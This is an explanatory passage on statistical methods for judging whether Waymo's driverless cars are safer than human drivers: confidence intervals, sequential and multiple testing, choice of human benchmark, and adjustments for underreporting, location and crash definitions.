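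Faults in a national fleet would soon become apparent, because the fleet would reach 680 expected deaths in under three months. By then, a 10% excess would have caused about 70 extra deaths. Finding the faults early limits the damage only if officials monitor the deaths and can withdraw the cars quickly, which would be harder once millions of people relied on them. A lenient significance level, perhaps 20%, is defensible for a closely watched trial. For a national fleet, 1% or less seems more sensible, and moving from 5% to 1% requires about 60% more driving, as the table shows.

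### How Waymo calculates its intervals

Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals rather than test results, but a reader can use them as tests by checking whether the upper end of the interval for the rate ratio is below 1 or 1 + *m*. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so this is a one-sided test at 2.5%, and the expected number of crashes needed for a 10% margin rises from 680 to 864.

Waymo uses the exact Poisson method for the crash rate. Its published figures imply three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper limit on the expected count is 8.8, the average at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.6, the average at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by the distance gives a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles,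 far below the human benchmark of 0.21.

The percentage reduction depends on the human count as well. To calculate its interval, Waymo pools the cars' crashes with the human drivers' and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to put exact limits on the cars' share. In Waymo's example of 34 airbag crashes, the cars drove 0.40% of the combined miles, so at equal crash rates they would have had about 0.40% of the combined crashes, but they had 0.12%.

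Once the combined total is fixed, the number belonging to the cars follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. The method finds the largest and smallest shares that fit the data, using the same 2.5% tails. A share *s* then converts into a rate ratio:

*r* = *s* / (1 − *s*) × (human miles / car miles)

For the 34 crashes, the estimated reduction is 71%, and the interval runs from about 59% to 80%.

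"Exact" means neither method relies on a bell curve. Because crashes come in whole numbers, both intervals usually cover the true value somewhat more than 95% of the time, which makes them conservative. They can still be wrong if the human benchmark is wrong.

The intervals matter most in cities with little driving. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in both Atlanta and Austin because its cars had none in either city. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance in Atlanta and about 3.6 in Austin, so the upper end of the interval is almost twice the human rate in Atlanta and 1.03 times the human rate in Austin. The Austin result therefore narrowly fails a superiority test at the 2.5% level but would pass at 5%.

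### Looking again every quarter

Waymo regularly adds new data to its website. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported the update through September 2025, and Waymo has since published figures through December 2025 and then June 2026. Each update is another chance for luck to look like a real difference. If the cars were exactly as safe as people, someone who checked a 95% interval at four equally spaced points would find a significant difference at least once about 13% of the time. With ten checks, the figure is about 19%. Half of these errors would make the cars look safer than people.

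Sequential tests prevent this by making each check stricter. With four planned checks, Pocock's method uses a 98.2% interval at every check instead of a 95% one. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires extremely strong evidence at the first check but uses a nearly ordinary 95.7% interval at the last. Both methods require the tester to plan the number of checks, which is awkward for a website with no planned end.

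Other sequential tests allow any number of checks. One compares how probable the record would be if the cars caused half as much harm as people with how probable it would be if they caused the same amount. For *x* crashes where human drivers would have had *h*, the ratio of these probabilities is

0.5ˣ × e^(*h*/2)

If the cars are no safer than people, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The cars can therefore pass as soon as *h* reaches 6.0 + 1.39*x*. A fleet with no crashes passes once human drivers would have been expected to have six, compared with three in a single test. A fleet that halves the harm passes, on average, at about 20 expected human crashes, which is almost the same number as a single test planned with 80% power needs.

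With three serious-injury crashes, Waymo would need an *h* of about 10, and its actual figure is 58, so repeated checking can't explain the result. The estimate has also stayed steady, at 92% fewer such crashes after 170.7 million miles and 95% fewer now. A company with a small advantage, or one claiming parity, would have much less room for error.

### Many outcomes and many cities

Testing many outcomes at once causes a similar problem. Waymo gives separate results for four main outcomes and five cities, and also divides airbag and injury crashes by type, which alone adds 16 comparisons. If the cars were no different from human drivers, about one of those 16 would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

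The usual way to account for running several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of tests. Gottschalk and colleagues apply it to the separate parts of a perception system. With 16 comparisons, each has to pass at a significance level of about 0.3%, which roughly doubles the driving needed for a parity claim.

Waymo marks 14 of its 16 comparisons as significant, and by a calculation from its rounded counts, 13 of those would still be significant after the correction. The other one is a leftover category of airbag crashes, in which the cars had two and human drivers would have had about nine. The two comparisons that Waymo doesn't mark as significant are also of airbag crashes: head-on collisions, where the cars had 9 and 13 were expected, and secondary crashes, where they had 19 and 30 were expected.

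The categories could also mislead if researchers chose them to highlight favourable results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) makes this less likely by using eleven crash types taken from established classifications of human crashes.

An operator that runs a separate test for each city should correct for multiple testing if it claims that its cars are safer in *at least one* city, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. The claim that they are safer in *every* city needs no correction, because the cars must pass all the tests, and a wrongful pass is then no more likely than in a single test. But requiring them to pass every test lowers the power. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of confirming a true advantage, all five will do so only 33% of the time.

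For a claim about aggregate risk, the simplest solution is to name one main outcome before the test and assess it across all locations combined. Serious-injury crashes are a reasonable choice. City results can then serve as a check for local problems and don't each have to reach significance.

### When the human benchmark is wrong

Sampling error in the benchmark is negligible for Waymo, but it matters more in a trial that observes a new group of people alongside the system. If both groups have the same exposure, the variance of the comparison doubles, so showing parity within 10% takes about 1,360 expected crashes in each group instead of 680.

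Errors that don't shrink with more miles are a larger danger. Waymo raises its human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It says that reporting may differ between cities, and that a confidence interval for the adjustment isn't straightforward to calculate because the estimate combines several sources. The published intervals therefore leave out this uncertainty.

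The omission is tolerable for Waymo's result, because even with no adjustment for unreported crashes its cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than people, compared with the published 82%. But it could change the outcome for a claim of parity. If people actually failed to report 25% of injury crashes, an adjustment based on 32% would make the human benchmark 10% too high, and a fleet with an injury-crash rate 10% higher than people's would appear to be as safe as they are.

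If the human benchmark is wrong, a longer test only makes the wrong answer look more certain. A 10% margin is of little use when the benchmark itself may be wrong by 10%. The claim should therefore be accepted only if it still passes with the lowest benchmark that the evidence supports. Alternatively, an advocate could widen the interval to include a range of adjustments to the benchmark.

### Choosing the margin before the data

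An operator who picks the margin after seeing the data can always pass, so the 5% level no longer limits the chance of a wrongful approval. It is more honest to report the upper confidence bound and let readers apply their own margins. For the earlier record of 36 injuries against an expected 40, the operator can say that the data rule out an excess of more than 19%.

Preregistration is the stronger remedy. Before collecting the data, the tester publishes the margin, the main outcome, the human benchmark, the significance level and the dates when anyone will check the results. Researchers running trials of medical AI similarly state a margin in advance. Regulators should decide who sets the margin for the public, since operators benefit from a wide one.

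Waymo has adopted part of this practice. It publishes benchmarks and methods first, including a benchmark for fatal crashes, and compares its vehicles with a benchmark once an earlier power calculation suggests that a significant result is possible. Waiting for enough miles doesn't bias a test if the decision about when to run it depends only on distance. But withholding an inconclusive interval for the death rate keeps the public from learning how high that rate could be.

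Waymo has also changed its methods while collecting data. Waymo (2025) describes the website as a "living dataset" that will take in new methods as well as new data. In notes from January 2025, it corrected eight crashes in a downloadable file that still used an older way of identifying injuries, although the published rates already used the new one. By September, it had added the serious-injury outcome to its comparison file and replaced a combined result for Phoenix and San Francisco with one for all locations except Atlanta and Mountain View, where it had driven too few miles.

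None of this suggests manipulation. Waymo documents the changes and keeps the old files available. When an analysis changes, the best protection is to run the old method alongside the new one for a while, so readers can see whether the change altered the result. Waymo uses a separate internal process to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, and checks that judgement afterwards with the crash comparison. Statistical significance is therefore not a condition for release.

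### The probability that the system is safer

A claim that passes a test at the 5% level can still have much more than a 5% chance of being false. Suppose a tenth of the fleets that companies submit are as safe as people and the rest are exactly at the limit of the margin. A test with 80% power passes 8% of all submissions correctly and 4.5% wrongly, so more than a third of the approved fleets should have failed.

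Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the system is safer, which is what most people want to know, but the answer depends on the prior, the assessor's initial beliefs about the rate ratio. The table shows three assessors who see the same invented record of 36 injuries against an expected 40, and then a record ten times as large. The sceptic initially expects the system to cause 25% more harm than people do, and the optimist expects 50% less. Each of these two priors carries as much weight as a record with 20 expected injuries. The third assessor starts by treating every ratio as equally likely.

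| Assessor | Probability of being safer, 36 against 40 | Probability of being safer, 360 against 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 47% | 96% |
| Every ratio equally likely | 70% | 98% |
| Optimist | 97% | 99% |

With the smaller record, the optimist would approve the fleet under a 95% rule, while the sceptic would think it slightly more likely than not to be worse than people. Critics of the Bayesian approach object that a developer could win approval by being confident. Its defenders reply that a standard test leaves out real engineering knowledge, and that its users also make choices when they set the margin and the level. Conservative Bayesian methods, such as Zhao and colleagues', are meant to narrow the dispute by requiring the assessor to specify only part of a prior.

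Both sides have a point, but the critics' objection is stronger when the developer supplies the prior. A regulator could instead require the claim to pass under a sceptical prior published in advance. The regulator would still have to plan for repeated checks. After each check, the Bayesian probability that the claim is true is correct for someone who accepts the prior, but a rule that approves the fleet the first time this probability passes 95% will approve more unsafe fleets than a single check would.

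With a large record, the choice of prior hardly matters, and Waymo's injury results would persuade either assessor. The prior matters much more for deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three over the whole distance Waymo has driven. A prior with the weight of 20 expected deaths would count for nearly seven times as much as that record.

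## Which humans should the system be compared with?

The human benchmark depends on which drivers it includes. A car that causes half as much harm per mile as the average driver may be only slightly safer than a sober driver. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo concedes that "at least as safe as a human driver" is hard to define. The company considers the test for a new driver's licence too low a standard, and looks instead for the behaviour of a "nominal safe driver".

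| Comparison group | What a lower rate of harm would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | Harm would fall if the system took over a typical share of driving | The group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers |
| Sober, attentive drivers | The system is safer than people who drive as they should | Nobody knows how far they drive |
| Professional or ride-hail drivers | The system is safer than people paid to do the same job | Their hours, routes and vehicles are unusual |
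| Drivers of recent vehicles | The advantage comes from the driving and not from a newer car | Mileage by vehicle age is hard to obtain |
| A modelled ideal driver | The system handles emergencies better than an attentive person would | The model gives no crash rate |
| The person the system replaces | This particular journey becomes safer | That person is often unknown |

Most published comparisons use all drivers. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) chose the existing human fleet because they wanted to measure how adding driverless cars changes the crash record. They limited the group to cars and light trucks on ordinary streets but included drunk drivers.

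Professional drivers can be a stricter benchmark for crashes overall but a looser one for fatal crashes. According to *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, a heavy truck must drive 2.6 million miles without a crash to show an advantage, compared with Smith's 725,000 for a car, because truck drivers are trained and cover much of their distance on relatively safe freeways. For fatal crashes, the truck needs 241 million miles and the car 300 million. This implies that trucks have more fatal crashes per mile than other vehicles, probably because of their weight.

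Newer vehicles protect their occupants better than older ones, and many brake automatically in an emergency. Anyone who compares new robotaxis with human-driven cars of all ages therefore credits the software with some of the safety that comes from the newer vehicle. This is a mistake if the question is how well the software drives, but a passenger who takes a robotaxi instead of an old car does benefit from the newer vehicle.

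A robotaxi may replace a drunk driver, a careful commuter or no driver at all. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey adds a car to the road. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) warn in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population.

Some people would prefer a comparison with the best drivers. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) discusses a survey by Nees in which most of the 504 participants wanted an automated car to rank between the 95th and 99th percentiles of human safety. But crashes are too rare to rank individual drivers. The largest US study of everyday driving recorded 1,148 crashes among 3,546 people. At least two-thirds of them had none, so a car held to the 99th-percentile driver's record could not have any crashes.

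### Taking impaired drivers out of the benchmark

A benchmark for competent drivers has to leave out impaired driving, and it has to leave out the miles as well as the crashes. If impaired drivers account for a share *c* of the harm and a share *m* of the miles, then

competent rate = overall rate × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *m*)

Suppose that drunk, drugged and exhausted drivers account for 40% of road deaths and 4% of miles. The number of deaths per mile for everyone else would then be 0.60/0.96, or 62.5%, of the overall rate. Excluding the impaired drivers would lower the benchmark from the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to 0.68.

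The stricter benchmark requires more miles because its lower death rate means more driving per expected death, and because the car's advantage over it is smaller. The table uses the exact test from earlier, with 95% confidence and at least 80% power.

| Advantage over all drivers | Advantage over unimpaired drivers | Miles to show the first | Miles to show the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, if nobody dies | | 275 million | 440 million |
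| 80% | 68% | 578 million | 1.3 billion |
| 50% | 20% | 1.8 billion | 21 billion |
| 20% | None (28% worse) | 12.9 billion | No distance is enough |

A company whose car is 50% safer than the average driver would need more than eleven times as much driving to show that the car is safer than an unimpaired driver as it would to show that the car is safer than the average driver.

Both shares in the example are assumptions, and *m* is the harder one to check. Police often record a driver's blood alcohol after a crash, but crash records can't show how many miles people drive drunk without crashing. Fatigue and distraction are hard to establish even after a crash. If impaired drivers drove 15% of the miles instead of 4%, the benchmark would fall by 29% instead of 37.5%.

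The harm share is also easy to overstate. In some alcohol-related fatal crashes, a drunk driver hit a sober one. These crashes belong in the sober driver's record, because a driverless car will share the road with the same drunk drivers.

Naturalistic driving studies supply some of the missing mileage, because researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record ordinary driving as well as crashes. Goodall used the largest such study, SHRP 2, which followed more than 3,500 US drivers over 30 million miles. Analysts had classified what the driver was doing in 905 crashes and in 19,732 short samples of crash-free driving.

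Goodall defined a "model driver" as one who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Such driving accounted for 12.3% of the crashes. He didn't have its share of the driving, so he worked backwards from distraction, which was present in 68.3% of crashes and 51.93% of the ordinary samples, and which doubled the crash risk compared with model driving:

2 = (0.683 / 0.5193) / (0.123 / *b*)

Solving for *b* gives 0.187, so model driving made up 18.7% of all driving. It produced only 12.3% of the crashes, so its crash rate was about a third below the overall rate. Goodall applied this reduction to the rate of 20.2 crashes per million miles from *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (2016) and got about 13.5 crashes per million miles.

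An analyst who removed distracted drivers' crashes but kept their miles would conclude that attentive drivers crash 68% less often than drivers in general. The difference is only 34% when those miles are also removed.

Excluding only non-sober driving barely changed Goodall's benchmark, from 20.2 to 20.1 crashes per million miles. Nearly all of the one-third reduction came from limiting the benchmark to attentive, cautious driving. SHRP 2 crashes include even low-speed bumps that cause no damage, so these results don't show that alcohol matters little in fatal crashes, and the reduction can't be applied to deaths.

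Goodall's estimate is also based on less data than the study's size suggests. Only about 111 crashes happened during model driving, so chance alone gives the rate a standard error of nearly 10%, as large as the non-inferiority margin in many of the earlier examples. The model driver also isn't the safest in his results. People with a child in the back seat crashed half as often as the model driver, at 6.7 crashes per million miles. They may drive more gently, or at safer times and places, but the figures don't separate these explanations.

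### A simulated driver who never looks away

Removing a risky habit from the data doesn't necessarily show how people would drive without it. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo object to Goodall's method because drivers who aren't using a phone are more likely to be doing something else distracting. They instead compared Waymo's software with a simulated driver they call NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict".

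NIEON's reaction time comes from a model of surprise. A driver might first expect an oncoming car to wait before turning left. As the car begins to turn, evidence builds up against that expectation until the driver acts, so the delay depends on how suddenly the threat develops. The researchers estimated these delays from recordings of real drivers. After the delay, NIEON brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.3 seconds, and it may swerve at the same time.

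The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. After excluding unsuitable roads and vehicles, the researchers had 72 crashes and 91 drivers whom they could replace with Waymo's software in simulation.

Of those drivers, 52 had started the conflict, for example by running a red light. The software did not start these conflicts and avoided every crash. The other 39 drivers had to respond to someone else's action. Three of them were struck from behind and could not have prevented it. In 20 cases the software prevented an emergency by ordinary means such as slowing early, which left 16 emergencies for the comparison with NIEON.

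| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Scanlon and colleagues (2026) report the same results in the version published by SAE, the engineering society. The difference in collisions comes from only two cases. If the software and NIEON were equally good, both cases would favour the software a quarter of the time. The injury results are stronger evidence. NIEON collided six times, always with a vehicle turning left across its path, and the software had the lower injury risk in all six, mainly because it reacted sooner. If the two were equally good, all six cases would favour the software only 1.6% of the time.

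But NIEON is a benchmark only for emergency reactions. It takes over from Waymo's software at the moment of conflict, at the speed and position the software chose, so the study can't show whether an attentive person would have approached the scene more carefully. In one case, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit. NIEON took over at the limit, the speed set by Waymo's software, and its crash carried a slightly higher risk of injury than the real one.

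Converting the result into harm per mile also requires knowing how often each kind of emergency arises. Old crashes involving human drivers are a poor source of information about mistakes that only a machine would make. Waymo built the software, the reference driver and the simulator, although the outside firm that reconstructed the crashes didn't know what the reconstructions were for.

NIEON is still a demanding standard for the skill it covers. Waymo (2022) says no human performs at that level, since everybody looks away sometimes. Even a driver who always reacted with average skill would probably have a much lower crash rate than the average person, who sometimes doesn't react at all. Waymo used the comparison with NIEON, among other methods, to decide when to remove the human driver in Chandler, Phoenix and San Francisco, and later to evaluate new software.

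### Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco

Ride-hail drivers do the same work as robotaxis, on the same streets. In 2023, Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) published a crash rate for San Francisco ride-hail drivers. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national statistics don't suit this purpose, because they include only crashes reported to the police and don't break down mileage by type of location.

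The study covered 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018, on roads with speed limits up to about 35 miles per hour. UMTRI monitored a large fleet, and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute monitored a smaller one with more precise instruments. Some cars belonged to both fleets, so the researchers could see how many crashes each system missed. Cruise, a robotaxi company that supported the study, developed a Bayesian model that combined the data from both fleets and added an estimate of the missing crashes. According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, the result was one crash per 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million, which the company adopted as the benchmark for its own cars.

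*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) suggests that the figure may be too high. The method may have counted a crash twice when the two systems recorded it slightly differently. The researchers also calculated a "high confidence" rate for a small part of the city but applied a different, higher rate to the whole city.

The combined rate is higher than either fleet's own rate, which was 36.2 recorded crashes per million miles for UMTRI's and 50.5 for Virginia Tech's. The two fleets recorded about 217 crashes in total, but the combined rate implies about 364. Some increase is reasonable if the systems missed minor crashes. But Virginia Tech's data, the more precise of the two, include only 21 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, that fleet's true rate could be anywhere from 31 to 77 per million miles.

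Chen and Shladover derive a much lower benchmark from records Uber filed with California's regulator. In 2020, Uber's drivers had 2,158 reported crashes over 139 million miles in San Francisco, or 15.5 per million miles. This rate is probably too low, because drivers don't report every crash to Uber, while robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact.

Whether Cruise's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers depends on which of these benchmarks is used. In Chen and Shladover's data, the cars had 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles, or 60.5 per million. That is 7% below the ride-hail benchmark but nearly four times Uber's rate. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles over about a million miles, which is slightly below Uber's rate and far below the ride-hail benchmark. Chen and Shladover consider the driverless samples too small to settle whether either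 company's cars are safer than human drivers.

The benchmark also determines how far a fleet must drive before a company can claim success. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) follows Cruise in assuming that ride-hail drivers are mainly to blame for half of their crashes. On that assumption, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 92,000 miles without causing a crash to show with 95% confidence that it matches those drivers. Using only the larger fleet's rate raises the distance to about 166,000 miles.

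They conclude that Waymo's cars had passed, with five at-fault crashes in 1.24 million miles. At the ride-hail benchmark rate, human drivers would be expected to have 40 over that distance. But Uber recorded its driver as primarily responsible for only 494 crashes, which lowers the expected number to about four. Even if Uber's drivers were also to blame in every undetermined case, the expected number would be about nine, and five crashes would be too many to pass at the 5% level.

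The ride-hail study is easier to trust for more serious crashes, because Cruise found no disagreement between the two detection systems about crashes with a meaningful risk of injury. It counted 66 of these, or one per 85,000 miles. A fleet would need to drive about 510,000 miles without causing one. However, this benchmark covers only one occupation. Chen and Shladover note that ride-hail drivers work long hours and are more often young and male than other drivers, all of which raises their risk, so the ride-hail rate does not represent the average driver or a particularly competent one.

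### The average driver or the competent one

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS say a self-driving car can legitimately be compared either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. They use the first comparison, partly because its data are simpler and quicker to obtain. They add that a crash rate below the human one doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

The argument for comparing the system with the average driver is based on public health. Autonomous cars would replace drunk and distracted drivers too, so a comparison that excludes them misses some of the lives the cars would save. A car that is 20% safer than the average driver would prevent a fifth of road deaths if it took over all driving, even if sober drivers are safer than the car.

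The opposing argument is based on what society demands of anyone allowed to drive. Goodall observes that a car matching the human average is "somewhere between drunk and sober", and he thinks it would be irresponsible to introduce one that crashes as often as an occasional law-breaker. The legal phrase "careful and competent" supports the same view. Goodall also gives the counterargument that society already tolerates some of the risk, since it could require speed limiters and alcohol locks in every new car but doesn't.

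The public-health argument is incomplete because it assumes that the cars replace a cross-section of drivers. In the earlier example, the car that is 20% safer than average is 28% more deadly than an unimpaired driver. If such cars took over a tenth of all US driving, spread evenly across drivers, they would save about 650 lives a year. If they took over the same distance from unimpaired drivers only, they would cause about 570 more deaths a year. Advocates of the average benchmark therefore need evidence about who gives up driving, and a sober rider is no safer because the average includes drunk drivers.

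A claim that a system is as safe as a *competent* human should have to pass the stricter test, a comparison with competent drivers, and the comparison with all drivers should be reported too. A similar choice arises in medicine, because clinicians also differ in skill. If the system has a large advantage, the choice may not affect the verdict. Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police. If competent drivers crash a third less often than drivers in general, as Goodall estimates, the cars still crashed about 52% less often than they do. The upper end of Teoh and colleagues' interval for the rate ratio is 0.40, so this record would show an advantage unless competent drivers' crash rate were at least 60% below the overall human rate.

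## How are the conditions and records made comparable?

Two analysts can both compare against all human drivers and still calculate very different benchmarks. Waymo puts the human rate for San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. They also count the crashes of Waymo's cars differently, at 0.67 and 0.31 per million miles. The reduction is therefore 90% by Waymo's figures and 76% by those of IIHS.

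Human driving and driverless operation are recorded differently, so an analyst has to adjust one record or the other. The table lists the main mismatches and how each one distorts the result if ignored.

| Mismatch | Effect on the machine's result |
|---|---|
| Operators report trivial contacts that never enter police records | Looks worse |
| People leave many of their own crashes unreported | Looks worse |
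| Human figures include freeways, which the fleet avoids | Looks worse |
| The fleet drives mostly in the busiest parts of a city | Looks worse |
| Human figures include trucks and buses | Either way, usually slight |
| The fleet drives more at night than people do | Looks worse |
| The fleet's cars are often empty | Looks better for injuries |
| Operators tow cars that have little damage | Looks worse if towing counts as a sign of severity |

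Most of these mismatches make the machine look worse by comparison, so most corrections improve its result. The corrections are still worth making, but an operator that overcorrects will set a benchmark that is too easy to beat.

### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, US rules required operators to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. Police records of human crashes usually start at about $1,000 of damage, or $300 in Arizona. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Comparing the rate of all reported collisions with the human rate of police-reported crashes would make almost any fleet look dangerous.

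The simplest remedy is to compare only outcomes that both records capture fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments, although this leaves fewer crashes to analyse. Since June 2025, operators no longer have to report crashes with damage of $1,000 or less unless somebody was hurt, the automated car struck something or no other vehicle was involved. No record of human drivers' crashes leaves out the same set, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of crashes involving any damage with the human rate.

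The human and fleet rates must also count the same unit, either crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

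Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or wasn't touched, because police data don't count such vehicles either. As a result, neither record counts a vehicle that causes others to collide but isn't touched itself.

### Adding the crashes that people don't report

The 32% in Waymo's adjustment for unreported injury crashes comes from a 2023 study for the US road safety agency by Blincoe and colleagues. Since the police know about the other 68%, the adjustment is

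estimated rate = police-reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

Correcting for 32% underreporting means dividing the reported human rate by 0.68, which multiplies it by 1.47. A reported rate of 2 per million miles becomes 2.94, whereas adding 32% would give 2.64, which is too low.

Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes only in its benchmark for injuries of any severity. It has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported, and it uses the police-reported rate for serious injuries without adjustment. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks are therefore probably somewhat low, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

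For ordinary injuries, the benchmark could instead be too high. Teoh and colleagues point out that the method assumes people's unreported crashes resemble the minor ones that operators have to report. That assumption would inflate the benchmark if most of the unreported human injuries were too slight for even an operator to record. The national figure may also be wrong for a particular city, but even with no adjustment, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 85%.

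### Asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police

IIHS left the human record unchanged and removed minor crashes from the autonomous system's record. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, and merging them left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened while a person was driving, and two more that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

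For each incident, three researchers read the operator's narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police. They tried to ignore the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. A bump that two ordinary drivers would forget about can crack a robotaxi's sensor, which can cost thousands of dollars and disable the car. The researchers always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

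They answered "yes" for 80 of the 736 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, 22% of the total. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. Keeping the "maybe" cases was cautious, because with only the "yes" cases Waymo's overall reduction would have been 88% instead of 68%.

The coding is subjective, but researchers can test how much that matters. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and the researchers discarded 308 of them, leaving 64. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the same distance. Waymo's count would match that only if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 crashes, or 45% of the 308.

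Federal records also show whether police were involved. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". The "no" group is so large that it contains about half of all the crashes with police involvement. If the institute had selected crashes by recorded police involvement instead of its own judgement, it would have kept about 180 crashes instead of 159. If Waymo's driverless crashes had risen in proportion, the reduction would have been about 64%. But police may respond to a robotaxi crash when they wouldn't respond to a similar crash in an ordinary car, so this isn't necessarily a better measure.

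Reading every narrative will soon take too long, because the number of incidents grows with the fleets. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint by Doyeon Jang that has not yet been peer reviewed, tests whether a language model can do the work using a written version of the rule. On a similar set of crashes, the model answered "yes" or "maybe" for 27%. It also changed its answer in about 18% of tests in which Jang edited a narrative in a way that should not have mattered, such as renaming the operator. A narrative can also leave out the decisive fact. The model rejected 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag because the operator's description never mentioned the airbag. IIHS avoided that problem by also checking the federal data field for airbags.

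### Matching the roads, vehicles and hours

Both analyses exclude freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars weren't operating during the IIHS study. People crash less often per mile on freeways, so including freeway driving would have made the human benchmark too low.

The remaining roads don't match well. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. A fleet that keeps to slow streets will tend to have milder crashes regardless of its skill, which would make Waymo look safer than it is. Teoh and colleagues couldn't correct for this because they had no mileage figures by speed limit.

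Waymo's benchmark covers only passenger vehicles, while the institute's covers all vehicles, again because its mileage figures don't separate vehicle types. Passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles, so the choice makes little difference.

Time of day is harder to adjust for. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If this is because the cars drive more at night, a benchmark averaged over the whole day is too low for them. But if they handle darkness worse than daylight, the benchmark shouldn't be raised to allow for that. Crash counts can't distinguish these explanations, and the human mileage data that Waymo uses are annual averages, which don't separate night from day.

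### Reweighting by where the fleet drives

Ride-hail customers tend to travel in dense districts, where human drivers also crash more often. Waymo corrects for this with a method from *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a 2024 paper by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues. The method divides the map into cells of about half a square mile and calculates the human crash rate in each. It then averages the rates, giving each cell a weight equal to its share of the fleet's miles:

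benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of fleet miles in the cell × human crashes in the cell / human miles in the cell)

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and they do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human benchmark of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. If the fleet has 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, its rate equals the overall human rate but is 45% below the adjusted benchmark. The adjustment can also make a fleet look worse. A fleet that stays in the suburbs and has 2.2 injury crashes per million miles is 8% below the overall human rate but 10% above the human rate in the suburbs.

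When Waymo introduced the method in October 2024, its benchmark for injury crashes across all its cities rose 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. The benchmark for police-reported crashes rose 22%, and the one for airbag crashes rose 18%. Waymo publishes the human crashes, human miles and fleet miles for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

Even half a square mile of city contains both quiet streets and difficult junctions. If the software plans routes around the junctions, the adjustment treats the fleet as if it had driven through them. Passengers still benefit from the safer route, but the result then measures the choice of route as well as the driving.

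### Why San Francisco has two benchmarks

Waymo's benchmark of 6.71 is 5.3 times the institute's 1.27. The table shows how removing Waymo's adjustments one at a time would change the result for its cars, using Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles throughout.

| Step | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 6.71 | 90% |
| Remove the adjustment for unreported crashes | 4.56 | 85% |
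| Remove the reweighting by location | about 3.5 | 81% |
| Include all vehicle types | at least 3.2 | 79% |
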